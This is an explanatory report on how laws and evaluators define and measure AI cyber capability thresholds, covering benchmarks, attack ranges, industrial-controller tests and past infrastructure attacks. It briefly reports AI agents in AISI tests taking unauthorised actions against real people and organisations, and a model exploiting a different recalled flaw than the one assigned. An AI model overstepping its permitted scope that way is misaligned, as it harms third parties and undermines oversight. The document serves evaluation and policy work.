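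The attack falls $200 million short of SB 1047's damage threshold, even though a hospital network is the kind of target the bill was meant to protect. But SB 1047 counted a series of attacks together, so a second, identical attack would have brought the total to $600 million and met the definition.

The attack does not qualify under the three state laws because the losses are too small and a person was in charge. Because of that second reason, even losses of $3 billion would not bring it under the cyber clause. If the model had acted alone, four such attacks would cost $1.2 billion, but they would meet the threshold only if a court treated them as a single incident. Anterola and colleagues point out the same limit when they compare SB 53's figure with annual estimates of cybercrime. Some of the $300 million might not count anyway, because lost income from cancelled operations is not obviously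 "damage to, or loss of, property". The attack would qualify if the model had acted alone and more than 50 patients had been seriously injured because of the delays.

New York's 2025 version might still have required a report of the attack. Its "safety incidents" included unauthorised use of a model, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A two-week hospital closure looks like good evidence that something worse could happen. The amended act has no such category, so the state might not receive a report.

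In Europe, the attack would qualify as a serious incident if a delayed operation left even one person seriously and lastingly ill and someone could trace that harm to the model. The disruption alone might not qualify, because the hospitals reopened and a lawyer could argue that it was not irreversible.

### Why legislators prefer outcomes, and what it costs them

A court can count injured people, hear evidence about losses, and decide whether a hospital is critical infrastructure. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a network was "reasonably hardened" or whether a model's help was "meaningful". People bound by a law also need to know what it covers, and a threshold of a billion dollars is fairly clear, even if it is unclear where an incident begins and ends.

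Definitions based on outcomes also stay useful longer than definitions based on technology. A 2023 statute that named a particular hacking test might already be useless. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, and all three depend on computing power or revenue. The law doesn't require the same review for "catastrophic risk", presumably because the legislature didn't expect a threshold of 50 casualties to become outdated.

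These definitions are little help in assessing a model before an incident has happened. An evaluator can't run a test for "more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident". Someone has to judge which skills would make such an incident likely, how many people would misuse them and how well the victims would respond. The state laws leave those judgments to developers, who have a commercial interest in the result.

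Naming a target wouldn't solve this, since almost any model "could attack" a badly defended hospital. A law that applied only after a hospital had closed would come too late to affect the model's release. SB 1047 addressed the problem with a standard of unreasonable risk, but a developer would still have needed capability tests to judge that risk.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't set a level of cyber capability at which safeguards must begin, so a developer that sets its own threshold too high and then follows it may have broken no rule.

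## How well can the difficulty of a model's cyber tasks be measured?

Evaluators can measure fairly well how difficult an attack a model can carry out on a target that nobody is defending. Their scores allow comparisons between models and have risen steeply. The scores are much less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level. The best models now get nearly full marks on many tests, results depend on how much computation the tester allows, and few tests include the defences that the thresholds mention.

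### Capture-the-flag exercises

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF). A tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model must exploit the flaw to retrieve the text. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't. Most exercises test one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

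The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, grades its exercises by the experience a person would need to complete them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the scale, which runs from tasks that require a technical background but little knowledge of security to tasks that require more than ten years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

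A test is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in solve rates on standard CTFs from 6% to more than 75% in twenty months, and Anthropic's figure of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a widely used set. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to assess its High level, one of them a CTF set, because models had saturated both.

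Harder tasks would help, but they are scarce. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at expert level, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

### Benchmarks built from real flaws

Other benchmarks use flaws found in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 flaws, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed program, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and has to write an exploit. The benchmark gives credit for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the flawed code to making the program run any code the attacker chooses ("arbitrary code execution"). These stages show how far a failed attempt got, which a CTF usually can't do.

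In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

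Six weeks later, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts works, so this score may not be strictly comparable with the July scores.

OpenAI doubts its own result because Astra's training data may have described these flaws. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and broke in through that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. But the new version will have the same problem once later models train on data that includes those flaws.

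New benchmarks can also be almost saturated when they are released. In the same system card, OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, and Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts.

FrontierCyber has more room at the top. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gives the model current software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34. The results by level are odd, though:

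| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the lowest three levels. Chance may explain some of this, but the results still suggest that experts are poor at predicting which real systems will be difficult for a model. That is a problem for any grading that treats difficulty as a single scale.

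### How AISI computes a time horizon

A time horizon expresses difficulty as the time a human expert would need. AISI explains its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

1. AISI assigns each task a length. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.
2. It runs each model on the tasks, allowing 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)
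3. It uses the success rates to estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length.
4. It finds the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's and have the same token limit.

The usual tool for the third step is a logistic curve. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent estimate, adopts this method from METR. If *t* is the task's length, the chance of success is

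p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where *a* reflects the model's overall skill and *b* how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the reliability level the evaluator chooses. Suppose that each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. If the odds are four to one (80%) on two-hour tasks, they are two to one on four-hour tasks and even (50%) on eight-hour tasks. The model's time horizon is then two hours at 80% reliability and eight hours at 50%.

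AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

The trend is better supported than any single model's time horizon. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months, and the independent cyber estimate, based on five sets of tasks, is about five months.

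AISI's suite then proved too easy to measure the limits of two models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, nobody can calculate the length at which it would start to fail. AISI could tell that both models were well above the earlier trend, but not which was better or whether a new, faster trend had begun.

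### What the token limit hides

AISI knows that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. It keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed on too many of the suite's tasks for AISI to estimate a time horizon.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 CTF tasks, and all ten were still improving at the end. Newer models solved harder tasks when given more tokens, so a fixed token limit tends to underrate the newest models most. They recommend reporting a model's ability as a curve across amounts of computation instead of a single score.

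Attackers have no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. If a threshold specifies a time horizon but no token budget, the developer therefore has considerable control over the result through its choice of budget.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine skills into a whole attack. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

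The table combines results from AISI and from its joint assessment with CAISI. Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | None reported | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
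| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | – |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

GPT-5.5 completed the range The Last Ones twice in AISI's first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 come close to finishing it on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so the range is also approaching saturation.

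Ten attempts are also too few to rank the leaders. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds six times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and one that succeeds three times could have a rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, but AISI points out that the average doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

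Kimi K3's single success matters more for policy than for ranking, because its developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Kimi K3 completed the range despite never achieving arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. A model can evidently take over a weak network without being able to write the most powerful kind of exploit, so its grade depends on which test the evaluator chooses.

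The range is easier to attack than most real networks. Its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

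### Ranges with defenders

AISI said in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, but the posts listed on its blog up to October 26, 2026 included no results from such a range. The research institute RAND, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also calls for tests with active defenders.

Other researchers have started to run tests with active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let an AI agent attack several simulated networks, first undefended and then with a second AI agent defending. On two of the networks, with 6 and 30 computers, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, the defender reduced the number of captured computers by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed. Across all the scenarios,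 the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% without a defender and from 0% to 55% with one.

Even ordinary protections make tasks harder. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep their access to a system after breaking in. Turning on the system's built-in security controls cut success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points on the same 128 tasks, and no agent then succeeded more than 13.3% of the time. The agents often mistook a blocked command for an ordinary error and repeated it with small changes.

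These results don't show that defended networks are safe from AI. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that some agents can already alter their attack code to get past a computer's defences. But a high score on an undefended range is clearly a poor guide to performance on a defended one. Irregular's results also support this. Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's short exploitation tasks, up from Sol's 85%, but only 52% on evading detection, where Sol had scored 51%. An evaluator who tested only exploitation would have missed that evasion had hardly improved.

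A test with defenders is harder to interpret, because the score depends on the defender as well as the attacker. If a model's success rate falls from 40% to 20% between two tests, evaluators have to find out whether the defenders improved. They could keep the defences fixed, but then the range would eventually saturate like the others.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI used to give models open internet access during range tests, but it is tightening that access after agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026).

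### From eight hours to a tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses task difficulty to define cyber tiers. It is a template for developers, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. A model reaches the first tier if it succeeds half the time on offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second tier requires the same success rate on 40-hour challenges. The first tier's safeguards include identity checks for users of advanced cyber abilities and monitoring for criminal use. The second tier would restrict those abilities to highly vetted users.

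This is much more precise than "reasonably hardened" or "meaningful uplift", and two laboratories could at least compare their answers. On AISI's evidence, Mythos Preview passes the first tier comfortably, although that evidence consists of six tasks and few timed experts. METR's description of the tier also requires an attack to cost no more than hiring human experts. Mythos Preview probably meets that condition easily, since a long run costs roughly $85.

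AISI's tasks are too short to measure the second tier. The longest single task takes 12 hours, and The Last Ones takes 20. METR associates this tier with long campaigns against hardened targets, but a 40-hour challenge could contain no defences.

METR also reasons that a model in the first tier would lower the barriers to sophisticated attacks, "potentially enabling significant damage to critical infrastructure". Lower barriers are plausible, because models that do well on AISI's long tasks also tend to get far in The Last Ones. But damaging infrastructure would require three things that an eight-hour horizon doesn't measure: the operator's network would have to resemble the test systems, and the model would have to cope with the operator's monitoring and turn access into physical disruption.

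The inference can also fail in the other direction, because an attack that takes an expert less than eight hours can still harm infrastructure. The factory-password attack on a town's pump, for example, takes an expert minutes.

METR presents the tiers only as examples. It warns that the safeguards may be insufficient, that developers may need several tiers to cover all relevant scenarios, and that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier.

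### OpenAI's judgment of Astra

OpenAI had to apply a threshold whose definition does include hardness. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It tightened security for the model and paused any internal work with it that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and two days later it published the system card with the fuller evidence.

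The most relevant evidence came from tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had broken into a browser, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn previously unknown flaws in an operating system into a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the machine.

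The targets in these tests were hardened, unlike those in AISI's ranges, though the protections were built into the software and no security team was trying to stop the attack. The tests show that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in at least two hardened products.

OpenAI's threshold requires such exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI hasn't said how many that is. Its plain-language summary of the finding omits "critical" and refers only to "many well-protected systems". A browser and an operating system could count as critical because hospitals and power companies use both, but by that reasoning almost any popular software could count too.

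In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and databases, which supports the claim that it can attack many kinds of system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Its browser test, for example, ran with the browser's sandbox turned off. Irregular and OpenAI may both be right, because neither has defined hardness clearly enough for an outsider to compare OpenAI's hardened targets with Irregular's fully hardened ones.

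The phrase "cannot rule out" reflects a general limit on testing. A successful exploit proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used too few tokens or a poor prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do. Tests alone can never fully rule out the Critical level. They could confirm that a model has reached it, but only if OpenAI first decided which systems count, how they should be configured and how many a model must break.

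OpenAI does something closer to this for biology, where the system card gives numerical "indicative thresholds", some based on human experts' scores, but it gives none for the cyber tests. The decision that Astra had reached Critical was a judgment based on many results, and a different panel of experts could have chosen High from the same results.

OpenAI made the cautious choice to treat an uncertain case as Critical, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release as a result. It also expected the extra safeguards to slow or block some legitimate security work at launch.

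## Can a model's danger to power, water or hospital systems be tested?

Researchers can test this danger only in part. They can test whether a model can get into an industrial network and operate the equipment there, and in 2026 AI models did both in a laboratory. The tests can't show how long a town would go without water or how many patients a hospital would have to turn away, because that depends on the site and on the people who run it.

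### What a test would have to establish

To show that a model endangers a town's water supply, a test would have to establish that the model can reach the computers that control the water company's pumps, often through the company's office network. The test would also have to show that the model can operate the pumps through those computers, which takes some knowledge of the equipment. Finally, the effect would have to last, because the town would not lose water if a pump stopped for a minute and an engineer restarted it by hand.

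Evaluators can't test a model's danger by attacking a working plant. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service.

Equipment also differs from site to site. The security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack on one industrial controller (a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves) to work on another controller model from the same manufacturer. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, this took eight and a half hours, $536 in AI model fees and a lot of human expertise. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that water utilities use such controllers. A successful test on one controller therefore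 doesn't establish what an AI model could do to another, even a closely related one.

How long an outage lasts depends partly on the operators. SANS, a security training organisation, says the main lesson of Locked Shields, a military cyber exercise in Tallinn, is how to keep infrastructure running through a successful attack. A test of the attacking model can't measure how well a particular town's engineers would do that.

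### Cooling Tower

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, an AISI cyber range, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, in April 2026. The failure was weak evidence about its industrial skill, because the model got stuck in the IT sections. It had just become the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, but AISI warned against concluding from the two results that it was good at attacking corporate networks and bad at attacking industrial ones.

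In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI didn't say which skill had improved. The simplest explanation is that the newer version got past the IT steps and then had enough industrial skill for the rest. If so, the April version may have had that industrial skill too, but the range could not have shown it.

The difficulty arises because AISI arranges the steps of its ranges in a chain. Suppose one model gets through the IT steps 30% of the time and always succeeds at the industrial ones, while the reverse is true of another. Both would complete about 30% of their attempts. But the first model fails only at the IT steps, and a user could remove that weakness entirely by giving it access to the control network.

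A range's name can mislead in other ways. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional commercial research firm, though its name suggests a power company. It is much more difficult than the earlier ranges because its network is hardened and has no planted route for the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

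AISI attached many caveats to this result. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is still relevant to water and power companies because an attacker may have to cross a network like this one to reach a control room, but it is not evidence of what the models could do once they got there.

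Contest results have the same ambiguity. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an AI agent that ranked in the top ten during a 48-hour industrial security competition. The challenges used industrial material, but they included malware analysis, reverse engineering and the study of network traffic, which are also standard in ordinary security work.

### The model water treatment plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has a more realistic target, a model of a water treatment plant that includes both the computers and the physical process. In summer 2025, its researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to emulate attacks on this plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* explains that the purpose was defensive, since a plant's owner can replay an attack after changing the defences to see whether the changes worked.

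Claude had a lot of help. *PNNL's Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes a system called ALOHA, in which a person types a description of an attack and the AI works out how to reproduce it. The researchers had also prepared tools that made it easier for Claude to act on computer networks, and ALOHA works alongside Caldera, an existing program for rehearsing attacks.

The attack had more than 100 steps, and PNNL estimates that ALOHA needed three hours for work that would usually take weeks. The two organisations describe those three hours slightly differently, with Anthropic referring to reconstructing the attack and PNNL to defending against it. Neither account gives a success rate, a result without the prepared tools, or any measure of what happened to the water.

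Anthropic highlights Claude's resourcefulness in switching to another known method when a prepared tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed. The researchers told SIGNAL Media, in *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, that the attack they were replicating gave an ordinary user privileged access. Intruders do that in almost any office network, so the best-known result from the water plant shows a general skill at attacking Windows.

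The experiment is good evidence that a model can save time for someone who already has a description of an attack, which would be valuable to attackers as well. It is much weaker evidence that a model could work out for itself how to harm a water plant. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, so its limits are weak evidence of theirs.

### Real controllers, simulated tanks

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a university benchmark, distinguishes operating the equipment from causing a lasting effect. It connects four commercial controllers, each from a different manufacturer, to computer simulations of four industrial processes, such as filling a tank or heating a liquid. The AI agent starts with a network connection to the controller and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank too full. It must discover how the controller communicates and which of its values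 affect the process.

Five models made three attempts at every combination of controller and process, or 240 runs in all. The table shows how many runs reached each stage.

| Stage | Runs | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 80% |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 59% |
| Changed any value | 141 | 59% |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 | 57% |
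| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

If the researchers had stopped at the fourth row, they would have reported a success rate of 57% instead of 31%. In 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but couldn't sustain the harm. The control program often worked against it, and some goals required the agent to keep two quantities within limits at once.

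GPT-5.5 produced 38 of the 75 successes, in 48 runs. The other four models produced between 5 and 15 each. In a separate comparison of 90 matched runs, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more information about the state of the process. Successes rose from 38 to 57, although the agents were no better at getting into the controllers. Understanding the process was evidently a separate obstacle from getting access.

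The benchmark is harder to use for grading hazard because it counts an explicit refusal as a failed run, so the scores mix a model's ability with its safeguards. It is also harder to use because 30 seconds is a long time for a laboratory tank but not for a town's water supply. The researchers didn't test damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant or the response of human operators, and the agent started with access that a real attacker would have to gain.

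The contractor Booz Allen tested more of the route in its own isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They started from a foothold at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) reports that the models also manipulated physical equipment.

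This is the most direct evidence that models can both reach and operate industrial equipment. But Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The perfect score also means the test can no longer measure improvement. And moving a machine in a laboratory still falls short of cutting off a public service.

### Grids and hospitals

*CritBench* (2026) tested five models on 81 tasks set in digital electrical substations. The easier tasks mostly involve finding equipment and collecting information, while the harder ones include changing the physical process. A model could therefore get a respectable average score without being able to interrupt power. For target-based grading, the score on the hardest tasks matters much more than the average.

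The US government has begun to address the differences between sites. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for AI in power systems. Evaluators can change one component at a time, such as the model's tools or the network it attacks, and measure the difference. They can also make a scenario gradually harder until the model fails. The announcement included no scores, but evaluators could use this design to check whether a result from one system holds on others.

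Hospitals have had much less attention. One scenario in *Synthetic APTs* (2026) includes a simulated health-care organisation with a monitoring server, which is ordinary IT. There seems to be no public test in which a model attacks medical equipment.

That gap is less serious than it looks, because locking the patient records may be enough to close a hospital. A general test on an office network is therefore more informative about hospitals than about water plants, where the attacker still has to interfere with the pumps. But no network test can show how well the staff would manage with paper records or whether nearby hospitals could take the patients.

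### Threat modelling as evidence

Developers fill these gaps with threat modelling, which traces a path from a model's capability to the harm. For the water company, a model might find a flaw in the remote login software, which an attacker uses to reach the office network and then the control network. The pumps then stop, and the engineers can't restart them for a week.

Each link requires different evidence. Cyber ranges provide some evidence about the break-in, and PLCBench provides some about the pumps. Testing the model can't show whether the engineers could restart the pumps, so that evidence would have to come from the company's staff, maintenance records and emergency drills.

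The Frontier Model Forum recommends several sources for such judgements:

- past attacks and current incident data
- surveys and consultations with experts
- workshops that bring together AI researchers and security specialists
- tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an attack step by step

It also advises developers to state their assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources the attacker would need. An outsider can then challenge a specific assumption, such as that the company has no spare pumps.

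The evidence is often indirect. The Forum's two examples of catastrophic precedents, NotPetya and the Morris Worm, both spread through ordinary computers. They help in imagining how an attack on hospitals might spread, but much less in predicting how an attack would affect a turbine. The Forum also suggests comparing each scenario with a model's benchmark scores. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests general programming, so someone still has to judge how the score relates to the risk of a week-long water outage.

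The main advantage of threat modelling is that it can cover an entire path, including the parts nobody can safely test. Its main weakness is that two competent groups may reach different conclusions, with no experiment to decide between them. Developers can reduce this problem by testing the links they can and saying which ones rest on opinion.

Uplift is one of the links they could test more often. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others use only existing tools, such as a search engine. PLCBench and Cooling Tower have no such comparison group. They measure what an AI agent can do, so experts have to estimate the uplift.

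### What general tests can miss

The best argument for target-specific tests is that wrecking a plant takes knowledge that breaking into a network doesn't. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) bases this argument on about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but attackers have to understand a machine to know which command will destroy it. Most attempts have done no serious damage because the attackers lacked that understanding.

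A model might supply that knowledge. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that during a real intrusion at a water utility, Claude recognised on its own that the industrial system was important. Two models could get the same score on a general test such as The Last Ones even if only one of them understands refrigeration, water chemistry and turbine control. Only a test that includes an industrial process could show that this model is more dangerous to a plant.

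Some evidence suggests that a general ranking of models might not predict how well they can attack industrial systems. Sabin reports that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan such attacks, using information it gave them about the targets. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%, while the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36%.

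Frenos didn't name the models, so readers can't compare these results with the models' general cyber scores. Some of the low scores might reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. The models also only wrote plans, so the test didn't show whether those plans would have worked on real equipment.

### From four controllers to a whole sector

The usual reply to this argument is that a few simulated sites can't support a verdict on "the power grid" or "the water supply". PLCBench's own results illustrate the problem. The agents managed to read data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the four controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. A laboratory with only one of these pairs would have concluded that getting into a controller was either almost no obstacle or a major one, depending on which pair it had.

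Zhou and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the systems they built. They can't say whether a particular communication protocol caused the difficulty, because each protocol appeared on only one controller. They expect unfamiliar equipment to become less of an obstacle, since agents can work out missing details by experimenting.

Reassuring test results are the riskiest to generalise. A model that could disrupt half the plants in a country's water sector would still fail at all four plants in a random sample about one time in 16. Real test sites are not chosen at random, because researchers use equipment they own and can safely break. The plants most at risk may be small ones with old controllers that no laboratory has copied.

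## Do the hardest attacks hit the most important targets?

Often they don't, and the difficulty of an attack is a poor guide to how much people depend on its target. In 2021 criminals used a single stolen password to get into the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The same year, specialists analyzed an exploit used against an activist's phone and ranked it among the most sophisticated they had seen. Some attacks are both hard and aimed at something vital, such as those that blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

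The older cases are useful even though AI played no reported part in them, because a model that could do what those attackers did could cause the same harm. In this section, the capability grade is based on the hardest step described by a victim, court, government or investigator, and the target grade is based on how much people rely on the system. Both grades are rough judgements.

### Three easy ways in

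Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide broke into its office network and encrypted computers for ransom. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the attackers had probably come in through an old remote-access profile that the company hadn't meant to leave in use (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). Carrier Management (2021) reported from the hearing that one password was enough, because the system didn't require a second proof of identity. Blount stressed that the password was complicated, and a month after the attack he still couldn't say how the criminals had got it.

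The attackers didn't need to know anything about pipelines. An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m., and by 6:10 Colonial itself had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe, because nobody knew how far the malware had spread or whether it would reach the control systems. The lines began returning to service five days later, after panic-buying and shortages. Colonial can move more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day, so the shutdown held back roughly half a billion gallons, minus whatever staff moved by running lines manually.

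A test like PLCBench, which checks whether a model can operate industrial equipment, would have missed this danger because the attackers only had to make the operator unsure whether its equipment was safe.

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between US pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. Witty (2024), who ran Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, described in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* how the attack on Change began in a similar way. On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They then moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways", copied data, and launched ransomware nine days after entering. UnitedHealth cut the connections to Change's data centres to stop the malware from spreading.

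Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small medical practices struggled to pay their staff. After about two weeks, 99% of pharmacies were processing claims again. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health-care providers to keep them operating. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare ups data breach estimate to 190 million people* puts the company's own losses for 2024 at $3.09 billion.

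Change Healthcare doesn't treat patients, so a developer listing critical targets might well have left it out. Target-based grading requires knowing which obscure companies hospitals depend on, and many people learned that hospitals depended on Change only when its systems stopped working.

The third case needed the least skill. From November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into industrial controllers at several US water utilities, including the municipal authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, a joint advisory by US and Israeli agencies, the controllers were open to the internet and probably still had the manufacturer's default password.

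This case closely resembles the pump controller in the two-by-two table, but the measured effect was small. The attackers put a political message on the controllers' screens. CISA warned that the tampering could disable a controller and that the access could have allowed worse. It didn't know whether the attackers had tried anything more, and it reported no loss of water. The group had falsely claimed attacks on critical infrastructure in Israel, so attackers' own announcements are a bad basis for a grade.

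According to the message, the attackers chose the target because its equipment came from Israel. Energy, food and health-care companies use the same controllers. An attacker who targets a brand will hit whichever services happen to have bought it.

A model whose skills stopped at these three break-ins would barely count under most developers' thresholds. OpenAI's example of automating a whole operation specifies a "reasonably hardened" target. Meta's specifies a network with multi-factor authentication, which was missing where the attackers entered Colonial and Change. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to get a substantial chance of "breaking critical infrastructure". The wording from G42, an Abu Dhabi company, fits these break-ins better. As quoted by Jackson and colleagues, it covers automating powerful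 operations against "unsecured or secured targets" if the operations could cause critical damage.

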